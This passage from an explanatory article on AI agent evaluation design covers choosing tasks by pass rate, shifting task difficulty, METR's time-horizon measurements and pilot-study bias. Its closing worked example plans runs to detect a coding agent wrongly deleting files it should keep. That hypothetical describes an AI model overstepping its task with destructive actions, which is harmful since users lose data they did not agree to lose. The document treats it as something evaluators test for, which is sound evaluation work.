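A simpler method is to choose one set of tasks for all agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts passed. Ndzomga compared this rule with other ways of choosing the same number of tasks, using eight agent benchmarks. Each method selected tasks using results from one group of agents, and Ndzomga checked how well scores on those tasks reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of other agents.

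| Tasks kept | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of 30 to 70 percent | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Even spread of difficulty | 0.88 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

The hardest tasks did badly because nearly every agent failed them. The easiest tasks did well partly because most of these benchmarks are hard, so their easiest tasks are often only moderately difficult.

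The rule failed on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, where only four of 65 tasks had a middling pass rate. On the other seven benchmarks, it removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, with an average correlation of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.87. Random selection gave an average correlation of about 0.89 on those seven, but a single draw could be as low as 0.54.

The rule therefore mainly protects against an unlucky random selection of tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had the most data (101 agents with five runs per task), random selection did as well on average, with a correlation of 0.98 for both methods. All the correlations are somewhat inflated because the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark used to produce the ranking.

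A task can have a middling pass rate across many agents even if no single agent has a middling probability of passing it. If half of the agents always pass the task and the other half always fail, its historical pass rate is 50 percent. One run per agent is then enough to tell the two groups apart, and more runs add no information.

Choosing tasks this way also changes what the score means, because an agent's average on tasks of medium difficulty is not its average on the whole benchmark. Ndzomga found that predictions of the full score became much less accurate for unfamiliar kinds of agents, and recommends reporting only rankings from the reduced set. Someone who wants to know how often an agent will succeed at ordinary work needs tasks that represent that work, including the easy ones.

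The rule also requires results on every task from at least five to ten earlier agents, but most benchmarks publish only overall scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that individual results should be public by default. Its archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items.

### Difficulty changes as agents improve

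Tasks that are moderately difficult for today's agents become easy for later ones. If agents improve by 2 units of log-odds, the pass probability on a task rises from 50 to 88 percent, and the information from each run falls from 0.25 to 0.11. If they improve by 3 units, the pass probability is 95 percent and the information is 0.05. Dong, Zhan and Hu found the same problem with pass marks. The mark that best separated older models left the ten best newer models tied.

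Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in *CurveShift*, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Meng and colleagues calculated how fast success rates rose in each difficulty band before and after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. They also fitted an item response theory model in which every task has the same discrimination and a single general ability rises over time.

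| Human time | Rise per year before | Rise per year after | Rise after, predicted from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 points | about 0 points | 2 points |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 points | 22 points | 29 points |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 points | 37 points | 39 points |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 points | 27 points | 26 points |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 points | 21 points | 13 points |

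Success on the shortest tasks stopped rising because agents already passed nearly all of them. Progress then became fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. The logistic model predicts this shift, because as general ability rises, the success rate in each band of task lengths passes through the steep middle of the curve. The longest tasks improved faster than predicted, but newer models also had newer harnesses, and the two effects cannot be separated with these data.

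If pass rates rose by 37 points a year, a group of tasks with a 50 percent pass rate would approach 90 percent in about a year. Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in ability can make a selected set obsolete even sooner, and recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if its ranking of agents diverges from the selected set's. An evaluator who expects to use a set for a long time should include some tasks that current agents nearly always fail.

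### How METR ran short of hard tasks

METR's time-horizon measurements are an example of agents improving faster than evaluators can add harder tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This method resembles item response theory with human time as the measure of difficulty, so tasks near the agent's horizon are the most informative.

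According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading agents of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for recent models noticeably more precise.

The improvement did not last. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks an agent fails as well as tasks it passes, and this model solved some of the hardest tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) notes that no task was longer than 30 hours, so the interval's upper end was more than twice the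 length of the longest task. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

More runs would have done little to fix this. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Even if every task in the mixed third had a pass probability of 0.5, which is where repetition helps most, increasing the runs per task from six to an unlimited number would reduce the standard error of the average success rate on such tasks by only about 4 percent. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29 percent.

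More runs also cannot remove uncertainty about the shape of the curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lowered the estimated 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. Where there are few tasks, the estimate depends largely on the choice of curve.

In November 2026, METR added harder tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

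Longer tasks are not always harder for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR had assumed. An evaluator who spread tasks evenly across that range might therefore get tasks of almost equal difficulty. Human time is a reasonable first guide, but the evaluator should check it against results from agents.

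### What a small pilot can and cannot show

A pilot in which the agent makes a few runs of each candidate task is a poor guide to any single task. An agent with a pass probability of 0.6 passes exactly three of five runs 35 percent of the time, but this also happens 13 percent of the time with a pass probability of 0.3 and 7 percent of the time with 0.9.

How often pilot results are misleading also depends on how pass probabilities vary across the candidate tasks. Suppose they follow the beta distribution used earlier, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Among tasks with three passes in five pilot runs, only about 63 percent have a pass probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The rest will be less informative than the evaluator expects, which wastes some runs but doesn't bias the comparison.

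Reusing the pilot runs as the baseline does cause bias. Suppose an evaluator wants plenty of headroom and keeps the tasks that the agent passed once in five pilot runs. Some of these tasks are hard, but on others the agent was unlucky, so in the same example their average pass probability is 30 percent, higher than the 20 percent observed in the pilot. If the evaluator uses 20 percent as the baseline, a new version that is no better than the old one will score about 30 percent and appear to have gained 10 points.

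This effect is called regression to the mean, and it also complicates the study of headroom. A task that scores low by chance seems to have more headroom, and it also tends to score higher next time even without a real improvement. Shah tested whether adding examples helped more on tasks with more headroom. The correlation between headroom and improvement was 0.48 when both were estimated from the same scores, but 0.24 when they were estimated from separate scores.

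The evaluator can avoid this bias by using the pilot only to choose tasks, then making new runs of both versions for the comparison. If results from other agents are available, the evaluator can use them to choose tasks and skip most of the pilot.

### A worked design for 1,000 runs

Suppose a company can do 1,000 runs to decide whether to replace its coding agent with a new version. It wants to know whether the new version succeeds more often, and whether it ever deletes files it should keep. The company has 100 suitable tasks with graders it has checked, and it knows how often similar agents passed each task.

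| Stage | Tasks | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 | 2 with the old version | 100 |
| Comparison | 100 | 3 with each version | 600 |
| Search for deletions | 3 | 100 with the new version | 300 |

About 60 of the 100 tasks should have middling pass rates among similar agents. Another 20 should be easy, to show whether the new version has broken something, and 20 should be hard, so that the set stays useful as agents improve.

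The pilot shows what a run costs, how much results vary between runs of the same task, and whether the tasks in the middling group are moderately difficult for this agent. If the old version passes 90 percent of its runs in that group, the company needs harder tasks. It should judge the group as a whole, because two runs reveal very little about one task.

The company has 300 runs of each version for the comparison. The table shows the smallest average improvement the company could detect with 80 percent power under different plans. As in the earlier example of paired agents, the within-task variance is 0.15 for each version, and the new version's advantage has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks.

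| Tasks | Runs of each version per task | Smallest detectable average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 43 points |
| 20 | 15 | 13 points |
| 100 | 3 | 9.8 points |
| 300 | 1 | 9.2 points |

Running each of the 100 existing tasks three times is almost as good as running 300 tasks once each, and the company does not have to write 200 new tasks. Repeated runs also show how consistent each version is, which single runs cannot. Once the company knows what a new task costs, it can use the formula for the best number of runs per task to find the exact balance between runs and tasks.

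The company should decide before starting whether it can accept this level of precision. If the new version is better by 5 points on average, the study has only about a 30 percent chance of detecting the improvement, so a result that is not statistically significant would be weak evidence against the new version.

The company also needs to adjust the average, because middling tasks make up a larger share of the study than of its ordinary work. Suppose the new version gains 3 points on easy tasks, 12 on middling ones and 5 on hard ones, and the plain average over the 100 tasks is 8.8 points. If half of the company's work is easy, 30 percent is middling and 20 percent is hard, the expected gain in practice is 6.1 points.

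To look for wrongful deletions, the company should instead pick three tasks in which the agent has to move, overwrite or clean up files, because the opportunity to delete files matters more here than difficulty. If the new version wrongly deletes files in 3 percent of runs on one of these tasks, 100 runs of that task have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such deletion. If none occur in 300 runs, 100 on each task, the company can be 95 percent confident that the average rate over the three tasks is below about 1 percent, but other tasks could still have a higher rate.

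These 300 runs should stay out of the comparison. They make up half of the new version's runs, so including them would give three unusual tasks as much weight as the other 100 together. If the new version deletes a file, the company will need similar runs of the old version before it can attribute the deletion to the change.
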